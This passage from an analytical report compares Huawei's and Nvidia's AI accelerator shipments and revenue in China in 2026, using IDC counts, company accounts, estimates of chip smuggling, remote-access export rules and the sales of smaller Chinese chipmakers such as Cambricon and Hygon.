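Extending a straight line through two points is weak evidence, particularly when one government licence can release a large batch of cards. IDC's forecast also gives some reason to doubt that Nvidia's shipments kept falling. GPU shipments fell 26% in the first half, so to end the year down only 9%, they must rise by at least 17% from the first half to the second. If Nvidia's shipments rose at the same rate, it would ship about 790,000 cards in the second half, and Huawei's would need to rise by 38% to match. Chinese GPU makers might take most of the increase instead, and the published figures don't separate their shipments from Nvidia's.

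A lead for the year to date would have been much harder by mid-September. Huawei would have had to match Nvidia's new shipments and also make up its 106,000-card deficit from the first half. If Nvidia kept its earlier pace, Huawei would have had to ship about 155,000 cards a month, 63% more than in the first half.

Xu could also have been wrong in good faith. If Huawei's incomplete data left out about one in six of the Nvidia cards that IDC counted, Huawei would have seen the two companies as level in the first half. If Huawei had counted only Nvidia's official shipments of new accelerators, it would have found almost none and concluded that it was far ahead.

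By IDC's count, Xu was wrong about cards shipped in the first half but may well have been right about the summer. IDC's count for 2025 became public in April 2026, so the count for this year will probably appear in spring 2027. Huawei will be ahead for the full year if it outships Nvidia by more than 106,000 cards between July and December. If Nvidia's shipments fall by another 31%, as they did between the previous two half-years, Huawei would draw roughly level by repeating its first half.

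## Comparing revenue

By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped more AI cards than Huawei in China in the first half of 2026, but very probably earned less from them. The revenue gap is hard to estimate because Nvidia reports hardly any sales of its main AI accelerators to China.

### Huawei's $12 billion

Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei based this forecast on orders for the Ascend 950PR, which had just entered mass production when the report appeared in spring. Customers can still cancel or delay those orders.

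IDC's card counts allow a rough check of these revenue figures. Huawei shipped 812,000 cards in 2025, so revenue of $7.5 billion works out at about $9,200 a card. At that price, $12 billion would mean 1.3 million cards in 2026. Huawei would have to ship about 727,000 of them from July to December, 27% more than in the first half. Its latest half-year growth was 13%, and it would need to triple its shipments to supply half of all the cards in IDC's forecast. If the 950PR costs more than earlier Ascend cards, Huawei could reach $12 billion with fewer cards.

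The $9,200 figure is probably too high for a card alone, because Huawei's AI chip revenue may include some of the server hardware around the cards.

A news aggregator gives Bernstein's 2026 forecast in dollars, as about $12.1 billion for Huawei and $2.0 billion for Nvidia. These amounts need some caution, because ABC News reports Bernstein's market shares but no dollar figures. They do fit the shares well, since the whole market would be worth $24.2 billion if $12.1 billion is 50% of it, and $25 billion if $2.0 billion is 8%. Rounding is enough to explain the difference.

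The match suggests that Bernstein's percentages are shares of revenue. Shares of cards would produce the same ratio only if Huawei's and Nvidia's cards cost about the same. If Bernstein did forecast revenue, IDC's card count can't disprove the forecast.

Morgan Stanley put the 2026 market at about $21 billion "from domestic suppliers", according to the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech. Bernstein's forecast leaves Chinese companies 80% of the market, or $19–20 billion, after Nvidia's and AMD's shares. The two estimates are close, and Huawei's expected $12 billion would be 57% of Morgan Stanley's total.

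Morgan Stanley's $67 billion forecast for 2030 includes foreign suppliers, so it isn't comparable with the $21 billion for Chinese companies alone. Chinese companies would supply 86% of the 2030 market, or about $58 billion. Their sales would grow 2.7-fold in four years, whereas comparing $67 billion with $21 billion gives 3.2-fold.

### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its other quarters end in April, July and October. In its quarterly report of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) gave its revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The April-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the July-quarter figures.

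| Three months to | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | Revenue from customers with headquarters in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $39.1 billion | $9.66 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $41.1 billion | $3.99 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | $4.55 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | $7.88 billion |

The last column shows that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers was $12.43 billion in the six months to July 2026, only 9% less than a year earlier. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's annual accounts, gives $19.7 billion for the year to January 2026, which leaves about $6.0 billion for the second half of that year. Revenue from these customers then doubled in early 2026, while IDC's count of Nvidia cards fell by 31%.

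Washington licensed small numbers of Nvidia's H200 AI accelerators for China from February 2026, but Beijing restricted the purchases. On 26 August Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that H200 shipments to customers based in China had brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July quarter, according to FactSet's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion, so those H200 sales were below $890 million.

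Those sales were also less profitable for Nvidia than most of its other sales. Nvidia pays a 25% tariff when H200s pass through the United States for inspection and has been unable to pass any of it on to customers. Kress said current sales of these chips reduced the company's gross margin. In the half-year, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to need.

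Nvidia (2025) reported no sales of the older H20 to customers based in China in the quarter to July 2025, although it sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. After the US government granted licences for H20 sales that August, the Chinese government restricted those sales too, and Nvidia was left with H20 stock it could not sell.

Nvidia assumed no "Data Center compute revenue from China" in its outlook for the April 2026 quarter, and made the same assumption for the July and October quarters. It reported $115.8 billion in total revenue for the October quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 again assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

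Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, shortens this to "excluding China", which is too broad because Nvidia leaves out only one category of Chinese sales and still sells gaming and workstation chips there. The assumption is also a cautious guess about the future, since Nvidia made it for the July quarter and then shipped some H200s to China.

### Headquarters and shipping addresses

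Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. That customer is often a distributor, a server maker or a company that builds graphics cards around Nvidia's chips. The chips may go to another country, and another company may end up using them.

If a Hong Kong company buys $100 million of gaming chips, builds graphics cards and sells them in Europe, Nvidia records the $100 million under China, although none of the goods stay there. If a Taiwanese company buys the same chips and sells the finished cards in Shenzhen, Nvidia records the revenue under Taiwan. Sorting revenue by shipping address would show where the chips were delivered, but it could also mislead, because Nvidia stores and distributes many of its products from Hong Kong, and goods delivered there may be on their way to another country.

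Nvidia's sales to users in China could therefore be higher or lower than $12.43 billion. That half-year "China revenue" is slightly more than Huawei expects from AI chips in the whole of 2026, but this does not prove that Nvidia is far ahead. Nvidia's figure includes everything it sells to Chinese companies, for use anywhere, while Huawei's covers only one product line.

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers was $7.88 billion in the July quarter, and gaming and workstation chips can't account for all of it. Nvidia's business outside data centres, which it calls Edge Computing, brought in $7.20 billion worldwide. Even if Chinese customers had bought every Edge product, another $680 million would have had to come from data-centre products. The true amount must be much larger, since gamers and engineers in other countries buy Edge products too.

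H200s and networking equipment could account for part of the difference, but the rest is hard to explain. US licensing rules for advanced chips also cover foreign sites of companies with headquarters in China, so those companies can't freely buy the chips for a data centre in Malaysia. If several billion dollars of the China figure paid for accelerators that ended up in China, Nvidia's position there would be much stronger than its comments on the H200 suggest. Nvidia implicitly denies this, writing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre compute market at the end of July.

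### Where 678,000 cards could have come from

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the 678,000 cards of unspecified models in IDC's count. Nvidia had not answered a request for comment when 凤凰网 reported that number. Dividing the money available under each lawful explanation by the number of cards gives the average price it implies:

| Explanation | Revenue available | Average price per card |
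|---|---|---|
| H200s sold in the July quarter | under $0.89 billion | under about $1,300 |
| The same, with April-quarter H200 sales also just under 1% of data-centre revenue | under $1.64 billion | under about $2,400 |
| Sales in early January, before Nvidia's half-year began | about $0.83 billion | about $1,200 |
| H20s bought by April 2025 and kept in stock | at most $9.66 billion | at most $14,200 |
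| The same stock, also covering IDC's count for late 2025 | at most $9.66 billion | at most $5,800 |
| Chips that need no licence, if they made up all revenue from Chinese customers | at most $12.43 billion | at most $18,300 |

The H200 can account for only a small part of the count. It is more powerful than most of the cards Huawei sold in 2025, so it is very unlikely to cost less than Huawei's average of $9,200. At that price, $890 million would pay for about 96,000 cards, 14% of IDC's total. The real number must be lower, because H200s probably cost considerably more and Nvidia's quarter includes most of July, which IDC's count excludes.

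Timing explains even less. IDC's half-year began on 1 January and Nvidia's on 26 January, so Nvidia recorded sales from those first 25 days in its previous financial year. At its average rate over the preceding six months, Nvidia would have sold about $0.83 billion of products of all kinds to all Chinese customers in those 25 days. Cards can also take a few weeks to get from Nvidia's warehouse to a Chinese server maker's customer, but that delay would only move a similar amount from one period to the next.

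Distributors and server makers could have bought H20s before Washington required a licence in April 2025, then sold them on in 2026. Nvidia would have recorded the revenue when it sold the chips, while IDC might have counted them when the finished servers shipped. If Chinese customers had spent all $9.66 billion of the April 2025 quarter on this stockpile, they would have paid $14,200 a card.

However, IDC also counted about 990,000 Nvidia cards in the second half of 2025, when Nvidia was selling almost no H20s in China. The stockpile would have had to supply those too, for a total of about 1.67 million cards, which lowers the maximum price to $5,800. That price would also leave no revenue for the cards that customers installed in early 2025 or for any gaming chips. Stock from 2024 could add to the supply, but companies would then have kept scarce chips unused for over a year. Rui Ma, founder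 of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply, ABC News reported. Some H20s may well have arrived late, but it is much harder to believe that hundreds of thousands did.

The best lawful explanation is that IDC's count includes weaker cards that need no licence. Nvidia confirmed that it could still ship "uncontrolled products to China, such as gaming and workstation GPUs". An operator can put workstation cards in a server and use them to run smaller AI models. IDC could then count them as data-centre accelerators and Nvidia as workstation products, each correctly by its own definitions.

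Nvidia's accounts show that some graphics products are counted as data-centre revenue, at least worldwide. Nvidia reports its revenue both by product and by market. In the six months to July 2026, its Graphics product segment, which consists of gaming and workstation GPUs, brought in $14.99 billion, while its Edge Computing market brought in $13.57 billion. Nvidia counts all revenue outside Edge as data-centre revenue, so that figure must have included at least $1.42 billion of graphics products. A year earlier, Graphics was smaller than Edge, so the same calculation showed no overlap. Kress's "less than 1%" referred only to H200s and would not have included any graphics products sold in China as data-centre revenue.

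A price of $3,000 per card is plausible too. At that price, 678,000 workstation or gaming cards would cost about $2.0 billion, or 16% of Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in the half-year. The actual percentage could be smaller, because Taiwanese companies also supply cards to China. A price of $10,000 is hard to believe, because the cards would then cost $6.8 billion, half of Nvidia's worldwide Edge revenue.

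This explanation also has limits. "Weaker" covers fewer products than it might seem, because the US rules of October 2023 require licences even for Nvidia's L4 and L40 data-centre cards and its RTX 4090 gaming card. The figure of 678,000 is also very high for products that Nvidia doesn't sell mainly as AI accelerators. IDC may have counted some cards that were never used for AI, or some smuggled accelerators. No published figure shows how many belong to each group.

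### Which company leads

Huawei is clearly ahead in revenue from AI accelerators sold directly and under licence. At the 2025 average price, its 572,000 cards would have brought in about $5.3 billion in the first half, or around $2.6 billion a quarter. Nvidia's H200 sales in its best-documented quarter were less than $0.9 billion. Huawei would still lead if a third of its revenue came from server hardware rather than chips. The Huawei figures are estimates, but only a large error in them would put Nvidia ahead.

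Bernstein's forecast looks much more accurate for revenue than for cards. Nvidia would need fairly strong H200 sales to reach $2.0 billion from licensed accelerators in 2026, and it includes none in its own forecasts. Huawei's expected $12 billion would be about half of a $24–25 billion market. The shares that iXBT reported as actual results in October, 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia, may therefore turn out roughly right for the year's official revenue, even though IDC's count almost rules them out for cards.

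The revenue comparison is less certain when it includes all the Nvidia cards that IDC counted. Nvidia's revenue from those 678,000 cards would match Huawei's $5.3 billion if their average price were about $7,800. If they were mostly workstation and gaming cards at $3,000 to $5,000, Huawei earned between 1.6 and 2.6 times as much as Nvidia.

A fairly small number of expensive cards could change that. Suppose ordinary Nvidia cards cost $3,000 and advanced ones $40,000. Nvidia's cards would be worth as much as Huawei's if about 88,000 of them, or 13%, were advanced. Almost all of the advanced cards would have to have been smuggled, because there were too few licensed H200s. Chinese buyers would have spent the money on Nvidia products, but Nvidia would have recorded the original sales under customers in other countries, and smugglers would have kept part of what the buyers paid.

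Two Morgan Stanley estimates for 2026 are a further reason for caution. In the spring, the bank expected Chinese suppliers to earn $21 billion from AI chips, and its October report put China's self-sufficiency in those chips at 45%. If the $21 billion were 45% of the market by revenue, foreign suppliers would earn about $26 billion, more than twice what Huawei expects. The bank may have changed its market estimate since the spring or measured self-sufficiency in another way. The $26 billion is also very hard to reconcile with Nvidia's H200 sales. However, it is close to twice Nvidia's half-year revenue from customers headquartered in China, and counting that revenue as Chinese AI chip spending would put Nvidia well ahead.

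## Nvidia chips that sales figures miss

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that are missing from records of current lawful sales in China. Smugglers bring some in, and others run in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. Many more arrived lawfully before the US banned them and are still in use. All of these chips make Nvidia more important to Chinese AI than its sales suggest, but only the smuggled ones could change who led in IDC's count for the first half of 2026.

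Researchers usually measure these chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that US rules keep out of China, and one H100-equivalent is the 8-bit computing power of one H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and its H20 as 0.15.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculated that smugglers had moved about 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of their total computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

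Epoch estimated the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. It first used indictments and press investigations to list chips that had allegedly been diverted or gone missing. It reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, and gave a median of 700,000.

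The assumed detection rate is close to a guess, and Epoch allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The list also depends heavily on two cases, which account for 252,000 of its 282,000 H100-equivalents. One is the prosecution of employees of the American server maker Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia servers and denies smuggling any.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them. Epoch published its estimate before that statement. If Nvidia is right, up to 111,000 H100-equivalents would come off Epoch's list.

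Two other groups have made similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases for 2024 (CNAS (2025) gives a median and a very wide range). The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | – |
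| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS and ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges became public.

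Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters do. Two countries' trade records can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of $3.2 billion is large. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Supermicro case, it would equal roughly 100,000 chips through this route alone.

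Counts of documented shipments are far lower. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. It had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named, so its total is a poor estimate of the size of the trade.

### The prosecutions and Huang's testimony

US prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes:

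| US case | Quantity |
|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles, charges in August 2025 | about 1,600 H100s |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s, according to a plea deal |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s |
| Supermicro employees, charges in March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers, or about 80,000 chips |
| Earthmade Computer, arrest in October 2026 | more than $300 million of servers |

The chip numbers come from Epoch AI, and the Earthmade case comes from *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips. The Earthmade servers allegedly included RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s, so not every smuggled card is an expensive data-centre product.

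Prosecutors have alleged but not proved where most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case went after their first delivery. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that "most" of the servers the first buyer ordered went there. Grunewald gives another reason to doubt that the servers stayed in Thailand, where the reported buyer is based. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and the whole country has a few hundred.

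At the Supermicro price, Epoch's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025 would come to about $8.8 billion, more than the $7.5 billion that Huawei reportedly earned from AI chips that year. Epoch's low estimate of 110,000 chips would still come to $3.4 billion. These amounts make it misleading to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in a comparison with Huawei, as Nvidia has described it according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, though the description may be fair relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales.

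In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

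Huang had a strong commercial reason to deny the smuggling, so his admission is good evidence that the trade exists, but little evidence of its size. He also testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that it had not knowingly broken the export rules, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating Megaspeed.

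A much larger allegation rests on two unnamed people who know a former Megaspeed executive. They told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, Grunewald writes. That would be half of Epoch's median estimate for the entire trade, but the figure may overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

### Whether IDC counted the smuggled cards

IDC hasn't said whether its count of 678,000 Nvidia cards includes smuggled ones. Vendors usually ship those cards to another country first, so a count based on vendors' records would miss them. If IDC also asks Chinese server makers and buyers what they received, it may have counted many of them.

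No estimate of smuggling in 2026 is available, so the table below uses half of Epoch's 2025 figures as a rough guide. Every row uses the same figure for Huawei's shipments, 572,000 cards.

| Cards smuggled in the half-year | Nvidia's total, if IDC missed them | Nvidia's lawful cards, if IDC counted them |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 (low) | 733,000 | 623,000 |
| 140,000 (median) | 818,000 | 538,000 |
| 375,000 (high) | 1,053,000 | 303,000 |

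If IDC missed the smuggled cards, its count understates Nvidia's lead. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled cards would give Nvidia 38% of the market and Huawei 27%. If IDC counted them, Nvidia still led overall, but Huawei may have led in legal sales. Huawei would be ahead in legal sales if at least 106,000 of the 678,000 Nvidia cards IDC counted were smuggled, and Epoch's median estimate is above that.

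Even the high estimate of smuggling leaves about 300,000 of the Nvidia cards in IDC's figure unaccounted for. These were most likely workstation and gaming products that need no licence.

The trade may also have slowed in 2026. Epoch notes that investigators have disrupted several large operations. But the chips found in China Telecom's network in October were B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced, so the supply of new models had not stopped.

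### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

A Chinese company can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, run a model on Nvidia chips there and get the results back over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than its estimates for lawful imports and smuggling combined. About 410,000 B200s would provide the same computing power.

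ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips by adding up known and reported projects, giving each a range of possible sizes, and multiplying the total to allow for undiscovered projects. It calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties", and the multiplier is hard to test. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba, which reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

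ChinaTalk's figures imply that remote access gave China about 56% more computing power than it had domestically. King (2026) similarly found in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that American cloud companies could be adding over 60%, even if Chinese customers rented only a modest share of their chips. That share is an assumption, because the companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

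Until November 2026, US rules treated buying and renting chips very differently. Chinese-owned companies have needed a licence to buy advanced chips abroad since November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, but BIS (2026) also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already held. Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips if the owner and its parent were not Chinese, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that they could also rent from data centres in the United States.

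BIS announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

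The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's rated trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which works out to 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s or 300 B200s. The clusters that account for most of ChinaTalk's estimate are far above it.

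Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies from this requirement.

Demand for this capacity was strong just before the rule came out. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters cited three unnamed sources, and some of the companies were still only discussing the idea.

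IDC counts cards shipped in China, so its figures should exclude Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That is appropriate for a measure of the Chinese market, but it understates how much Chinese companies depend on Nvidia. A company that rents 10,000 Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, and buys 10,000 Huawei Ascend chips in Shenzhen would appear in IDC's data only as a Huawei customer.

### Chips bought before the bans

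An accelerator appears in shipment figures once and then works for years. China's lawful purchases of Nvidia's main data-centre accelerators since 2020 come to about 1.93 million cards, according to ChinaTalk:

| Model | Years of lawful sale | Cards | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
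| H20 | until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

More than three quarters of the cards are H20s, which are less than three years old and still useful for inference.

IDC must be counting many products that ChinaTalk leaves out, because its figure of 2.2 million Nvidia cards for 2025 alone exceeds ChinaTalk's total for more than five years. Adding IDC's 2.2 million cards for 2025 and 678,000 for early 2026 to the 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s gives a wider estimate of the installed base, 3.31 million. The true number on IDC's definition must be higher, because this sum excludes everything Nvidia sold in China in 2024.

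ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C cards. If that count runs to the end of 2025, adding IDC's figure of 572,000 for the first half of 2026 brings the total to 1.82 million. The narrow rows below include only Nvidia's main accelerators, among them the 40,000 or so H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China since December 2025.

| | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's share of the two |
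|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: new cards, Jan–Jun 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 | 54% |
| Wide: installed by June 2026 | at least 3.31 million | 1.82 million | at least 65% |
| Narrow: new cards, Jan–Jun 2026 | at most 40,000 | 572,000 | at most 7% |
| Narrow: installed by June 2026 | 1.97 million | 1.82 million | 52% |

Nvidia's share of installed cards is higher than its share of new ones under either definition, and much higher for the main accelerators. These figures assume that no cards have worn out. Some of the A100s are six years old, but excluding every A100, A800 and H800 would lower Nvidia's share under the narrow definition only from 52% to 46%.

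On the narrow definition, Nvidia led Huawei by only about 150,000 installed cards in June, and Huawei was shipping 95,000 a month. At that pace, Huawei would have passed Nvidia by late August, before Xu spoke. Adding Epoch's 466,000 smuggled chips to Nvidia's total would delay this until about January 2027, even if smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025. On the wide definition, Nvidia's lead was still growing in June.

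IDC was right to leave older cards out of its 2026 figures, since it had the chance to count them in the years they shipped. Leaving them out doesn't bias the comparison of new sales. It misleads only readers who take Huawei's share of those sales as its share of the AI chips that Chinese companies use.

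## The other Chinese chipmakers

Nvidia's share of the AI cards shipped in China fell by 21 percentage points between 2025 and the first half of 2026, but Huawei gained only about eight of those points. The other 13 went to smaller makers, nearly all of them Chinese. Some sell to any customer, while others exist mainly to supply Alibaba or Baidu.

### Shares of the smaller makers

T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, had 7% of the market in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported by TechNode. Cambricon had 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The 2025 figures in the table are also from IDC, as reported by Khaleej Times.

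| Maker | Cards, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Cards, Jan–Jun 2026 | Share, Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| AMD and all others | about 419,000 | 10% | about 377,000 | 19% |

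The 2026 card numbers for T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon are calculated from rounded percentages of IDC's total, so each could be off by 10,000. Some reports give T-Head 256,000 cards for 2025 instead of 265,000, probably because someone swapped two digits. The difference is only 0.2% of the market.

Cambricon grew fastest of the four, shipping nearly as many cards in six months as in all of 2025. T-Head grew only as fast as the market, so it took hardly any share from Nvidia.

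The biggest change is in the last row, where AMD and the makers without a published share nearly doubled their combined share of the market, gaining about as many percentage points as Huawei did.

### Makers that sell to anyone

Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX have no parent company that takes most of their chips. All four are listed in Shanghai and publish quarterly accounts, so their chip sales are easier to check than Huawei's. The amounts below are in billions of yuan (about seven yuan to the dollar).

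| Company | Revenue, Jan–Sep 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit, Jan–Sep 2026 | Revenue, Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon (all products) | 14.95 | 58% | 2.85 | 5.86 |
| Cambricon | 9.53 | 107% | 3.71 | 3.53 |
| Moore Threads | 3.29 | 319% | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| MetaX (company forecast) | 2.54–3.11 | 106–151% | 0.59–0.72 | 1.22–1.78 |

**Cambricon** is the most profitable of the four. Its net profit was 39% of revenue, according to its third-quarter report (寒武纪, *2026年第三季度报告*, 2026). Its customers include China's largest internet companies, which were rapidly adding Cambricon and Huawei processors in June, Deng reported.

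Cambricon's accounts also provide a way to check IDC's count. The company's revenue was about 6.0 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If nearly all of that came from the roughly 100,000 cards IDC counted, the average price was about 60,000 yuan, or $8,500, which is close to Huawei's 2025 average of about $9,200. If IDC's count for Cambricon were badly wrong, the calculated price would probably look odd.

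Like the other companies here, Cambricon has no factory of its own. 字母榜's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site 虎嗅, cites an estimate that Cambricon will get 9–11% of the 2.6 million chips that SMIC can make in 2026 on its advanced N+2 process, or 234,000 to 286,000 chips. Cambricon shipped cards at a rate of about 200,000 a year in the first half, so it would have some room to grow if each card needs one chip.

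Cambricon has prepared to grow. Its inventory rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.7 billion at the end of September, more than its revenue for those nine months (李, 2026, *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*). Its advance payments to suppliers roughly quadrupled to 3.0 billion yuan, but its customers had paid it only 141 million yuan in advance. Cambricon is stocking up mostly with its own money and its suppliers' credit, and it will have a problem if the orders don't come.

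**Hygon** is larger than Cambricon, but it sells server processors (CPUs) as well as AI accelerators, and 海光信息's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) gives no separate revenue for the accelerators. At Cambricon's average price, Hygon's 60,000 or so cards would have brought in 3.6 billion yuan in the first half, about 40% of its revenue. An AI chip ranking based on total revenue would place Hygon well above Cambricon, although Cambricon shipped more AI cards.

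Hygon's current accelerator is the Shensuan 3. Its successor, due in the second half of 2026, should be twice as fast, according to *国产算力竞速，海光信息业绩稳增* (任, 2026). That post, on a self-publishing finance platform, also names ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as Hygon's partners but mentions no contracts with them, so it is weak evidence of sales. The server maker Sugon owns 28% of Hygon, according to *海光信息Q3营收同比增长45.46%，AI驱动高端芯片需求持续攀升* (张, 2026). Hygon has also been stockpiling, and in nine months it spent 2.4 billion yuan more on its operations than it took in, after a surplus of nearly 2.3 billion a year earlier.

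**Moore Threads** makes GPUs. Its main AI product, the MTT S5000, handles training and inference, and its buyers include cloud companies, AI developers, telecoms operators and research institutes, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026).

Moore Threads' revenue in the third quarter was up 1,774% on a year earlier, but the comparison is with an unusually weak quarter. The growth rate implies revenue of only 83 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, against an average of about 350 million in the two quarters before it. Revenue in the latest quarter was a little over four times that average, which is still very fast growth.

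Moore Threads only just breaks even. Excluding one-off gains and subsidies, it lost 131 million yuan over the nine months, although it made a small profit in the third quarter. Its gross margin fell from 62% to 54%, according to 卜 (2026), in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. It doesn't publish margins by product, so outsiders can't tell whether it cut prices, paid more for parts or sold a different mix of chips.

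Moore Threads and JD Cloud plan to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. At Cambricon's average price, the cards would cost about 6 billion yuan, nearly twice what Moore Threads earned in nine months. If the cards ship, this one project would raise Moore Threads' market share considerably.

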